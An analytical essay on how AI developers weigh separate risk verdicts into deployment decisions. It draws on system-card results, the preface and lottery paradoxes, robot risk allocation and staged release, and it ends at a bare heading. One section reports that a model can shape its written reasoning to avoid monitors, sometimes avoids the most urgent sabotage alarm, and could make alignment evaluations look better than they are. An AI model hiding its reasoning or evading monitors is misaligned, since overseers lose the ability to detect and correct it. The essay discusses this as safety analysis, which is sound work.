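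Such a test would be difficult to build from the tiers alone. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN risks and loss of control, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than tests before release. This is reasonable because influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model. But the lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers for this risk, unless the unpublished version of the framework contains them. Readers cannot tell from the public framework how much manipulation contributes to the overall risk.

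### Verdicts in recent system cards

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) uses the High and Critical levels of the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI treats it as High, but not Critical, for biology and chemistry.

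The biology verdict combines the results of eight tests. In the scores below for High, refusals count as successes, so that a model trained to refuse does not look less capable than it is.

| Test | Level | Astra's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 63% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | High | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | High | 90% | 80% |
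| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | High | 63% | 36% |
| Predicting how well virus shells package | Critical | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High and none of those for Critical, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for several of these tests were hard to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. So even within one domain, OpenAI had to judge a mixed set of results rather than apply a formula.

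OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely resembles the description of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the company's public governance framework. If OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Tier 3, it would have to add a fourth tier, because Measure 4.1 of the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

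The card's safety overview lists seven findings about the launch, ranging from cyber capability to safety for users under 18, and gives no combined rating. But OpenAI did weigh alignment against ease of monitoring. It found that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it was more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal company tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor, but was confident in releasing it anyway because of the better alignment.

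These two findings are connected. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Astra can control what it writes there much better than earlier models. When instructed to write its reasoning in a certain way, for example without particular words, it complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with this ability could make evaluations overestimate its alignment and make monitoring less reliable. If that happened, the strength that was supposed to make up for the weakness would partly result from that weakness.

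Other results limit this concern. Monitors with access to a model's actions caught far more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning. In one set of tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost no sabotage, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm in OpenAI's regular system. OpenAI added on September 9 that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring when interpreting the alignment results. It has also said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This rule covers two risks jointly and is closer to an overall criterion than anything in the framework's section on accepting risk.

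Anthropic relies more on comparisons. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, meaning the ability to do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. It judged the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly by comparison with Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, similarly compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk.

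These are still verdicts by area. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 referred to testing the model's "overall level of risk in several areas", which means the level within each area. But comparing models can support a conclusion about the whole without a common unit of risk. If a new model is no more dangerous in any area than an accepted one, its overall risk should be no higher, however the areas are weighted. ISO/TR 24971 suggests comparing medical devices for similar reasons.

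The argument works only if people use the two models in the same way and to the same extent. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted Anthropic's comparisons provided the company had checked whether halving the price and somewhat increasing the speed changed the conclusion. If people use an equally safe model three times as often because it is cheaper, the expected number of failures triples. He also complained that the autonomy tests were too easy for current models, which left Anthropic relying on impressions. Comparison with a predecessor is also inconclusive for a model such as Astra, which is better in some respects and worse in others.

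### Whether to combine unlike risks

Developers have good reasons to keep their verdicts separate. Deaths from a pathogen, stolen data and a manipulated election have no common unit. To add them, someone would have to decide how many stolen records are as bad as one death, and a developer who wanted approval could choose weights that gave a low total. A single score could also let good results on biology offset poor ones on cyber security, while separate verdicts show which team must act after a failure. Many of the estimates are also too rough to add, and a total would look much more precise than it was.

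But a developer can still ask how likely it is that every verdict is right. "The biological risk is acceptable" and "the cyber risk is acceptable" concern different harms, but each claim is either true or false. If the doubt about each of four such claims is 5%, the chance that at least one is false is between 5% and 20%. The developer can calculate this range without weighing deaths against harm to data, but needs a rough estimate of doubt for each claim, which a qualitative verdict may not provide.

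Risks that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable together. Suppose a provider set four limits like the one in METR's August draft, each allowing a 10% yearly chance of a different disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year could be as high as 40%, or 34% if the disasters were independent.

Risk also accumulates across companies. If ten providers each faced four independent risks, each at a limit of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 33%. No single provider could fix this, so only a regulator could set a limit on the total.

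Small harms can also add up. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A thousand separate frauds of $5 million each would cost $5 billion, though none would reach that threshold. The definition is broad enough for OpenAI to count them, but a team that looked only for incidents above the threshold would miss them.

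Perhaps the strongest reason to look at the whole is that different verdicts often rely on the same safeguards. In METR's example framework, a developer would guard against both biological weapons and manipulation by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Checks on users' identities appear under both cyber and biological risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a general safety approach that combines trained refusals, automatic classifiers and later detection of abuse. Sharing safeguards is efficient and often sensible, but a flaw in one could make several verdicts wrong at once.

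Suppose four risks are controlled by the same filters. Each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing severe harm while the filters work, and a 5% chance if someone finds a way to defeat them. If there is a 2% chance of that happening, each risk comes to about 0.2% a year, so all four might pass a limit of 0.5%. But about half of each figure comes from the chance that the filters are defeated, and if they are, the chance of at least one severe harm rises to as much as 20%. Adding the four figures gives a correct upper limit of 0.8% for the year, but the total doesn't show how much of the risk depends on this one safeguard.

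METR suggests testing each safeguard in proportion to how much the decision relies on it. A filter that supports four verdicts would then get more testing than any one team might think it needed. METR also gives sabotage by a model its own tier, partly because a model that interfered with a company's safety systems would disrupt its management of all other risks. Under Measure 7.2, a provider could likewise name the defeat of its filters as one condition that would invalidate all four justifications.

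## The preface and lottery paradoxes

A company may accept each of several hundred claims about a system while expecting, from experience with earlier systems, that at least one of the claims is false. Philosophers have debated since the 1960s whether such a position can be rational. Two short examples, about a book and a lottery, started most of the debate.

### An author and a lottery

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes each of the many statements in a new book. Readers and reviewers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains at least one false statement, and says so in the preface. Makinson gives a real example from a 1952 mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder, who thanks his colleagues and then mentions the errors "to be found herein".

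It seems sensible for the author to believe each statement in the book and also to believe the preface, but these beliefs can't all be correct, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong. Makinson says that the author is "being rational though inconsistent". The same is true of a philosopher who holds many views and expects some of them to turn out wrong. Believing that all of them were correct would seem rash.

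Henry Kyburg published the lottery example in his 1961 book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so if we can accept a statement without being certain of it, it seems reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Together, the 1,000 accepted statements imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will.

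A stricter standard doesn't remove the problem. Someone who accepts only statements that are at least 99.95% probable can suspend judgment about these tickets, but would have to accept that each ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery will lose. Makinson (2012) reports in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* that Kyburg later used a million tickets.

### Three principles that conflict

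The lottery brings three principles into conflict, which Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, names as follows:

- The Lockean thesis is that it is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold close to 1.
- The conjunction principle is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe that both are true.
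- The no-contradictions principle is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Suppose the threshold is just under 99%, so that a probability of 99% is enough for belief and 98.9% is not. The Lockean thesis allows someone to believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win. By the conjunction principle, they can then believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, then add ticket 3 and so on, until they believe that every ticket will lose and one will win.

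The two principles conflict well before that contradiction arises. The chance that the first 11 tickets all lose is 98.9%, which is below the threshold, so the conjunction principle allows a belief that the Lockean thesis forbids.

The author faces the same conflict. Suppose the book has 5,000 statements, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being false. The chance of at least one error is about 99.3%, so the Lockean thesis justifies believing the preface's admission of error as well as every statement in the book.

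### How the two cases differ

In the lottery, one of the 1,000 statements "this ticket will lose" is certain to be false. The book almost certainly contains an error, but it could be free of them. An author who gave up the preface's belief that the book contains errors would therefore be overconfident but might turn out to be right. Nobody who knows the rules of the lottery could sensibly give up the belief that one ticket will win.

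The tickets are also symmetrical, so a person who wanted to restore consistency by giving up the belief that one particular ticket will lose would have no reason to choose ticket 7 over ticket 8. An author, however, has separate evidence for each statement, such as an archive document for one and a half-remembered conversation for another, and can check the statement with the weakest evidence first.

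New information also affects the two cases differently. If ticket 7 wins, every other ticket must have lost. But an error on page 7 of a book doesn't show that the other pages are correct, and may be a sign that the author was careless elsewhere. Each losing ticket makes the remaining ones more likely to win, whereas each statement that passes a check usually leaves the others at least as credible as before.

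Makinson thinks the two paradoxes are most instructive together. The writer in the preface paradox need not use any numbers, so the problem isn't peculiar to probability theory. The lottery's probabilities are exact, so vagueness about what counts as belief doesn't explain the problem either.

### Giving up the conjunction principle

Kyburg kept the Lockean thesis and the ban on contradictions but rejected the conjunction principle. He held that it is reasonable to accept of each individual ticket that it will lose, but not to accept that all the tickets will lose. He joked that philosophers who applied the principle everywhere suffered from "conjunctivitis". Richard Foley and David Christensen later defended similar positions.

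The best argument for this answer is that the belief that every statement in the book is true needs its own support. The author has good evidence for each statement, but past books provide good evidence that they aren't all true. An author who followed the conjunction principle would have to believe that the book had no errors, even if every rival's book had contained some, and ought to be astonished when a reader sent in a correction. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), Christensen argues that logic constrains how confident people should be, for instance by ruling out more confidence in a conjunction than in one of its parts, but doesn't require their plain beliefs to be consistent.

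Makinson's first answer was more cautious. He thought the example showed that each belief is rational, but not that the whole set is. He admitted that this had a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, since the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, and the author can't work out from his argument which ones to change.

The main objection to dropping the conjunction principle is that people constantly need to combine what they believe. A doctor who believes that a patient has a bacterial infection, and also believes that the patient is allergic to penicillin, has to combine the two beliefs to choose a drug. Critics also worry that if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, someone shown a contradiction in their beliefs could accept it without changing their mind.

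### Why short arguments are safer than long ones

A theorem that the logician Ernest Adams published in 1966 largely answers this objection. It states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, which is the same limit that applies to a list of safety claims. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, so the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.

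If the doctor is 99% sure of each belief, the conclusion that this patient has an infection and can't take penicillin is at least 98% probable. Further reasoning doesn't lower this minimum, provided that each step is valid and adds no new uncertain premise. Using the same premise twice doesn't lower it either. In this sense, an argument is long if it has many uncertain premises, regardless of the number of steps.

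The table below compares Adams's guarantee with the lottery and with the 5,000-statement book. Each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1%.

| Premises combined | Guaranteed probability that all are true | That many lottery tickets all lose | That many statements in the book are all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% |

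With 10 or 50 premises, it hardly matters how the possible errors are related. With 1,000, the theorem no longer provides a guarantee, and the lottery shows that it can't be strengthened to provide one. Since only one ticket can win, no two statements that a particular ticket will lose can be false together, so the probability that one of them is false is exactly the sum of their uncertainties.

Makinson therefore calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with image compression. A sharp photograph survives a little compression, but repeated compression can ruin it. Someone who wants conclusions with a probability of at least 95% can combine five premises at 99%, but can't safely combine even two at 95%.

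He contrasts conjunction with adding a condition to an inference. A single added condition can destroy all of an inference's support. If a train runs on 99% of days, it is reasonable to infer that it will run today from the fact that today is a weekday, but not from the fact that today is a weekday and the track is under water.

Adams's theorem also explains why a contradiction among a few beliefs is more serious than one among thousands. If a set of statements can't all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 100%. In an inconsistent set of 12, at least one statement must have an uncertainty of 8.3% or more, which is a good reason to look for it. In an inconsistent set of 1,000, every statement could have an uncertainty of only 0.1%. A person whose views contradict each other on a single page therefore can't dismiss the contradiction as the author in the preface paradox can.

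By 2012, Makinson was willing to tolerate a known inconsistency if it involved a large number of statements and would take a lot of work to remove. The number that matters is the size of the smallest group of statements that contradicts itself, so a long book doesn't excuse two sentences that flatly contradict each other. He thought that dropping the preface's admission of error would ignore experience, and that cutting statements until the rest were almost certainly true would leave a very slim book (about 50 of the 5,000 statements in the example above). He thought the best course was to recheck everything, but only until the time and effort outweighed the benefit of finding another error.

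### Whether high probability is enough

Another answer avoids the contradiction by rejecting the Lockean thesis. The philosopher John Pollock, for example, argued that it isn't rational to accept that a particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery.

Suppose a newspaper misreports 1 football result in 10,000. A reader would normally feel entitled to believe a result it reports. Yet many people hesitate to say outright that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose, even though the newspaper is 100 times as likely to be wrong as the ticket is to win. A plausible explanation is that the report depends on the match, since the newspaper would probably have printed something else if the other team had won. The odds on a lottery ticket don't depend on the draw in this way, because they are the same for the winning ticket as for all the others.

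L. Jonathan Cohen gave a legal example of the same problem in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 tickets, so a spectator chosen at random has a 50.1% probability of not having paid. Few people think a court should order that spectator to pay on this evidence alone, because nothing connects them in particular with gatecrashing. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* treats merely statistical evidence as a separate challenge to the thesis, alongside the lottery and the preface.

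But requiring evidence specific to each statement helps only with the lottery paradox. The book's author has such evidence for every statement in it, so each one still qualifies for belief, and apparently so does the admission of error. A requirement strict enough to resolve both paradoxes would have to be much closer to certainty. Kyburg objected in 1963 that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

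The thesis is also hard to rescue with a technical exception for lottery-like cases. Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson showed in 2006 why a large class of such exceptions fails. Suppose there are finitely many equally likely possibilities, and a rule for accepting statements depends only on their logical form and probability. If the rule allows a statement that excludes even one possibility, it must also allow every statement that excludes the same number. Together, those statements exclude every possibility, so the conjunction principle again leads to a contradiction. To avoid this, the rule can allow only statements that are certain.

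A more radical approach is to replace plain belief with probabilities. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that people can be nearly certain of each of several statements and nearly certain that one of them is false, which is not a contradiction. However, suspending belief can cause practical problems. Makinson imagines watching a friend spend extravagantly on lottery tickets and saying nothing in the hope that one might win. Someone who relied only on probabilities could still warn the friend, but would have to calculate probabilities whenever a decision depended on several uncertain facts.

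### Beliefs that stay probable under new information

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory tries to keep all three principles. According to Staffel, Leitgeb aims to reconcile the Lockean thesis with the laws of probability and with beliefs that are consistent and closed under conjunction. His theory requires a belief to stay probable when new information arrives, and it lets the Lockean threshold vary with the situation.

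On this theory, a person's beliefs are exactly the statements that follow from one core statement. The core must remain more than 50% probable when the person learns anything compatible with it. Because all the beliefs follow from a single statement that could be true, they can't contradict each other, and any two can be combined into another belief.

Suppose a bus has a 90% chance of arriving on time, a 7% chance of being up to ten minutes late, a 2% chance of being later than that, and a 1% chance of not coming at all. A traveller can take "the bus will come within ten minutes of its scheduled time" as a core, which has a probability of 97%. If the traveller learns that the bus isn't on time, the core's probability falls to 70%, because arriving up to ten minutes late accounts for 7 of the remaining 10 percentage points. That is still above 50%, so the core is stable.

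The 1,000-ticket lottery has no such core beyond the fact that some ticket will win. Suppose someone's core excludes a win by ticket 7 but allows one by ticket 8. If they learn that one of those two tickets has won, the probability of the core falls to 50%, so it is not stable. But if the only question is whether ticket 7 will win, there are just two possibilities, and "ticket 7 will lose" is stable at 99.9%. Leitgeb treats belief as relative to the question under consideration. A ticket holder can therefore believe that ticket 7 will lose when asking only whether it will win, but must suspend that belief when asking which of the 1,000 tickets will win.

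The main objection is that the theory's answers can depend too heavily on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the author with 5,000 independent statements asks exactly which are true and which are false, the strongest belief the theory allows is that at least one is true. If the author asks only how many are false, the theory allows the belief, on the same evidence, that at most 11 are, which has a probability of about 99.5%.

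Leitgeb has suggested that an author who publishes a book is committed only to the vast majority of its statements being true. That is sensible, and it fits the second question well. But someone who relies on a particular statement, such as the dose of a drug in a medical textbook, needs a reason to believe that statement, not just a reason to believe that most of the book is true.

Stability can also permit beliefs that are not very probable. If a horse has a 60% chance of winning a race, the probability that it will win stays above 50% given any information compatible with its winning. "This horse will win" can therefore serve as a core, even though most people would call it a guess.

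### Acceptance as a policy

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen distinguishes belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. People can choose what to accept, but usually not what to believe. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister can accept that a client is innocent without believing it.

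Michael Bratman made a similar proposal in the same year and emphasised that acceptance depends on context. In one of his examples, a person planning building work is given a range of likely costs. To avoid running out of money, they plan on the assumption that the costs will be at the top of the range. They needn't believe this, and they would use a different figure if they were betting on the final cost.

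This explains the author's behaviour well. While writing a chapter, the author uses earlier statements as premises without considering the small chance that each is wrong. When deciding whether to set aside time for a corrected edition, the author assumes that the book contains errors. Each policy suits its purpose, and neither requires the author to combine all 5,001 statements in one argument.

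Cohen thought that accepting a set of claims, unlike believing them, commits a person to whatever they can see follows from them. This strengthens the objection to his proposal, because if the author accepts all 5,000 statements in a single context, they are also committed there to the claim that the book has no errors, which is 99.3% likely to be false. Calling acceptance a policy doesn't settle how many uncertain statements a good policy can include.

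Makinson makes a related criticism of "quick and dirty" reasoning, which treats any statement that passes some threshold as certain and lets it be combined freely with others. He grants that people sometimes lack the time or information to use a better method. But he thinks it foolhardy to ignore probabilities that can be estimated even roughly, and unlimited combination brings back the lottery paradox. A policy of acceptance is much easier to defend if it limits the total uncertainty of the premises used in any one decision, which Adams's theorem makes possible. Such a policy still leaves open what the author should believe.

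### Two elements of a civil claim

Courts face a version of the conjunction problem with a much lower threshold. In many civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each element of a claim on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers often interpret as a probability above 50%. Suppose a plaintiff has to show that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. The evidence makes each element 60% probable, and the two are independent. Each passes, but the probability that both are true is

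0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Cohen discussed this difficulty at length in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A court that checks one element at a time would hold the driver liable even though the whole claim is probably false. This involves no contradiction, but in 100 such cases the court would be wrong about 64 times if it always found for the plaintiff and about 36 times if it always found for the defendant.

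Independence matters a great deal at this threshold. If the two elements tend to be true together, the probability of both can be as high as 60%, and if they tend to exclude each other, it can be as low as 20%. The same witness may be the main evidence for both, in which case the probability that the plaintiff is right on both is higher than 36%.

The obvious remedy is to require the whole claim to be more than 50% probable. With two equally probable and independent elements, each would need a probability of about 71%, and with five, about 87%. Plaintiffs would therefore need stronger evidence for each element when the law lists more of them, which critics find odd. The higher standard seems reasonable if each element is a real requirement, because a longer list then contains more ways for the claim to be false. The criticism has more force if lawmakers only split one requirement into several,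 since the evidence for the whole claim is then the same as before.

Some legal scholars reject the multiplication. Kevin Clermont has argued that a claim is as strong as its weakest element, which would make it 60% here. The law-journal article *Beliefs and Probabilities* defends a similar separation between belief and probability and applies it to the preface. It treats the author's belief in the statements as uncertainty due to limited knowledge and the admission of error as a statement about chance, so the two don't conflict. This distinction is hard to accept for a finished book, because any errors are already on the page and the author's uncertainty about them is also due to limited knowledge.

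Edward Cheng proposed in 2013 that courts should compare the plaintiff's account with each specific alternative. In the example, the alternatives are that the driver was careless but didn't cause the injury (24%), that the driver caused the injury without being careless (24%), and that neither element is true (16%). The plaintiff's account, at 36%, is more probable than any of these. Cheng's approach fits how lawyers often argue, with one story against another, and explains why a plaintiff with two elements at 60% each might deserve to win. But the driver is not liable under any of the three alternatives, which have a combined probability of 64%.

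## Planning a deployment in which some accepted claim is false

Suppose a company approves an AI system on the basis of 500 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 500 are true is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The company can reasonably accept each claim and still expect about five to be false, just as an author can expect errors in a carefully checked book. Its deployment plan therefore needs to work even if several of the claims are false.

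### How many claims are false, and which

If the claims are independent, there is an 89% chance that between two and eight are false, and only about a 1% chance that more than ten are. But the planner cannot tell which ones. Dropping any single claim lowers the expected number of false claims by just 0.01. For a 95% chance that every remaining claim was true, the company would have to drop 495 of them.

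A common cause of error changes the spread of the number of false claims but not the average. Suppose the evidence for all 500 claims comes from one test environment, and there is a 4% chance that this environment misled the testers. If it did, each claim has a 20% chance of being false. If it didn't, each has a chance of about 0.2%. Overall, each claim still has about a 1% chance of being false.

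| How the claims depend on each other | All 500 true | Usual number false | More than 50 false | Expected number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 2 to 8 | Almost never | 5 |
| One test environment may have misled the testers | 34% | 0 to 3 | 4% | 5 |
| All true or all false together | 99% | 0 | 1% | 5 |

A company that prepares to repair about five faults is ready for the case in the first row but not the one in the second. In the second case, it will usually find one or two faults, or none, and may decide that its approval process was better than it had thought. The other 4% of the time, about 100 claims are false at once, and the company needs a way to stop everything that relied on the test environment.

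### Dividing one limit for the whole

Engineers who plan routes for robots also start with a limit for the whole and must divide it among many parts. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, plan a path for an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed of Monterey Bay. The closer the vehicle stays to the bottom, the better its maps are and the more likely it is to crash. In their simulation, the total probability of a crash over 20 time steps may be at most 5%. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint.

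By the union bound, the vehicle meets the limit if its crash probabilities at the 20 steps add up to no more than 5%. An equal division would allow 0.25% at each step. Ono and Williams compare an equal division to a racing driver who keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round. A good driver goes close to the wall only at corners, where it saves time, and stays well away from it on the straights.

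They call the division of the limit a risk allocation, and improve it in four steps:

1. Give every time step an equal share of the limit.
2. Calculate the best path that keeps the risk at each time step within its share.
3. Where the path does not use its whole share, reduce that share part of the way towards the actual risk.
4. Divide the freed allowance equally among the time steps where the path is at its limit, and return to step 2.

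Suppose the vehicle spends 16 time steps in deep water, with an actual risk of 0.01% at each, and four over a ridge, where the actual risk equals the limit of 0.25%. If step 3 closes half the gap, each deep-water share falls to 0.13%. That frees 1.92% in total, which is split among the four time steps over the ridge and raises each of their shares to 0.73%. If the error in the vehicle's depth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the safety margin over the ridge shrinks from about 28 metres to 24. Further rounds bring it close to 23 metres, and the total risk never exceeds 5%.

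Each round leaves the plan at least as good as before, but the method may stop short of the best plan. Ono and Williams prove in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that, for a large class of simple systems, a suitable algorithm cannot get stuck at an inferior solution, though their own faster algorithm can still stop early. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) applies the same idea to electricity grids and finds that adapting the shares reduced excess caution more than the other part of its method did.

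*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) gives a simple check on the result. In a good solution, the true risk is only slightly below the allotted risk. The aircraft rules instead fix each share, so if the landing gear uses a tenth of its allowance, its designers can't pass the rest to the team responsible for the flight controls. Risk allocation, by contrast, needs someone who can see the whole plan.

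A deployment plan also needs separate risk totals for failures that differ in seriousness. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a passenger who wants to fly past some scenery on the way to Bedford, Massachusetts. The flight plan may have up to a 1% chance of missing the scenery or the destination, but only up to a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Likewise, an AI developer should not allow more wrong payments because the system is expected to write fewer clumsy summaries than its limit permits.

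### Unequal shares in testing

The same idea can make testing cheaper. Suppose a developer wants to limit an agent's total failure rate to 1%. The agent's two types of failure need separate trials, which cost 1 unit each for the first type and 9 for the second. By the rule of three, supporting a failure-rate limit of p takes about 3/p trials with no failures.

| Limits for the two types | Trials | Total cost |
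|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 600 and 600 | About 6,000 units |
| 0.25% and 0.75% | 1,200 and 400 | About 4,800 units |
| 0.1% and 0.9% | 3,000 and 333 | About 6,000 units |

The cheapest shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs, here 1 to 3. The more expensive test gets the looser limit, but loosening it too far eliminates the whole saving. The cheaper plan is also slightly harder to pass because it has more trials in total. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 for each type passes it 85% of the time, compared with 89% for equal shares.

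If the developer needs only a limit on the total, 300 trials of each type are enough and use 3,000 units. Their combined result limits the sum of the two rates to 1%, as in the earlier example of ten experiments. Unequal shares are useful when each type needs its own limit, for instance because some customers will meet one type far more often than the other.

The developer must choose the shares before running the trials that decide approval. Ono and Williams can move allowance around freely because they calculate each risk from a model of the vehicle. But a developer who sees a failure in a trial and then gives that type of failure a larger share is changing the pass mark to fit the result. Pilot trials can guide the choice if fresh trials then test it. Slow detection causes a similar problem after release, because an allowance that looks unused may have been used by failures that nobody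 has noticed yet.

The limit on doubt can also differ between claims. Suppose 400 of the 500 claims are easy to check, such as "this account cannot delete backups", and the company can reduce the doubt about each to 0.01%. If the other 100 stay at 1%, the expected number of false claims falls from 5 to 1.04, almost all of it from those 100. A uniform threshold of 1% gives nobody a reason to do this extra checking, even though it is easy.

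### Which claims to check first

Most companies can't afford to recheck every claim, so they have to choose which ones to test. A simple way to rank claims is to multiply the probability that each one is false by the loss if it is. To decide which test to buy, a company also needs to know the test's cost and the chance that it would reveal a false claim. This calculation assumes that the company can prevent the whole loss by fixing any fault it finds.

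| Claim | Doubt | Loss if false | Chance that a test reveals it | Value of the test | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call summaries are accurate | 10% | $50,000 | 50% | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| The agent cannot exceed its payment limit | 1% | $2 million | 90% | $18,000 | $1,000 |
| Monitoring detects data theft within an hour | 5% | $1 million | 40% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The claim about call summaries is the most doubtful, and the claim about monitoring has the highest expected loss, at $50,000. But the payment test is the best purchase, since it saves an average of $18 per dollar spent. A test has no value if none of its possible results would change the plan.

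Evidence about a shared assumption can be worth far more than evidence about any one claim. In the earlier example, there is a 4% chance that the test environment misled the testers and about 100 claims are false. If each false claim costs $50,000, the loss would be $5 million, and an inspection with a 50% chance of finding the problem is worth $100,000. Repeating the 500 tests in the same environment could easily miss the problem.

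Expected loss is a poor guide when the harm is irreversible, because the calculation assumes that the company can recover from any loss and carry on. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi accepts some expected damage from AI training if the company can pay for all of it and does so, but considers unbounded damage a very different situation. Ono and Williams faced a milder form of this problem, with no good way to compare the value of a scientific discovery with the cost of a lost vehicle. A large penalty for failure doesn't help much either, because Ono and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee any limit on the probability of failure. For the worst harms, a company therefore needs a fixed limit on that probability, and can use expected loss only to rank the plans that meet it.

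Slow detection also distorts the ranking. If the company discovers wrong payments within a day but stolen data only after a year, its records will make the payments look like the larger problem.

### Relying on fewer claims at a time

If a feature needs 30 claims, each with a doubt of 1%, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 70%. If it needs only five, the chance is at least 95%. If the company could divide its 500 claims among 100 separate features, at most five features on average would rely on a false claim, and the rest could keep running.

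Real features are rarely so separate, because they usually share a model, a network and a set of accounts. Removing a permission is often more effective, since it makes some claims unnecessary. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that software that checks invoices does not need permission to pay them. Without that permission, the plan can replace many claims about how the software handles payments with the claim that the permission system works, which is much easier to check. But the company then relies heavily on that one claim and ought to test it accordingly.

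Long chains also form within a single task. An agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve a software issue, and a misunderstanding at the first step can affect all the others (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). If a person checks the agent's interpretation of the task before it starts, the later steps are less likely to build on a misunderstanding.

A short chain is not enough if one mistake in it would be irreversible. A 5% chance that a feature relies on a false claim may be tolerable for drafting letters, but not for deleting a hospital's only copy of its records. The company should not let the agent take that action without a further safeguard that doesn't share the same weaknesses.

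### Releasing in stages

A company can also limit the harm from false claims by starting with a small release. For example, if it has accepted the claim that an agent fails in at most 1 use in a million, it could try the agent in 1,000 uses before allowing a million more.

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in the first 1,000 uses | Expected failures in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 10,000 |
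| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |

The small release almost always catches the first fault, but it almost never catches all of them. The company can fix a remaining fault later if it produces ten badly written emails, but if each failure could kill someone, the small release has only postponed the harm.

Stages also fail when problems take longer to appear than the stage lasts. If an agent writes code with a security flaw that attackers discover after six months, a one-month trial won't reveal it. Early users may also differ from later ones, so a larger release can bring requests that the trial never included.

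OpenAI first researches a model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it, and then releases it to the public. It relies more on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows less about how well the model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. For GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

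The claims that matter therefore change from stage to stage. A false claim about a model's alignment may do little harm while the model is properly isolated, but a great deal once the model can use an employee's accounts. A good record in the first stage is partly due to the isolation, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave without it.

### Monitoring claims and reversing approval

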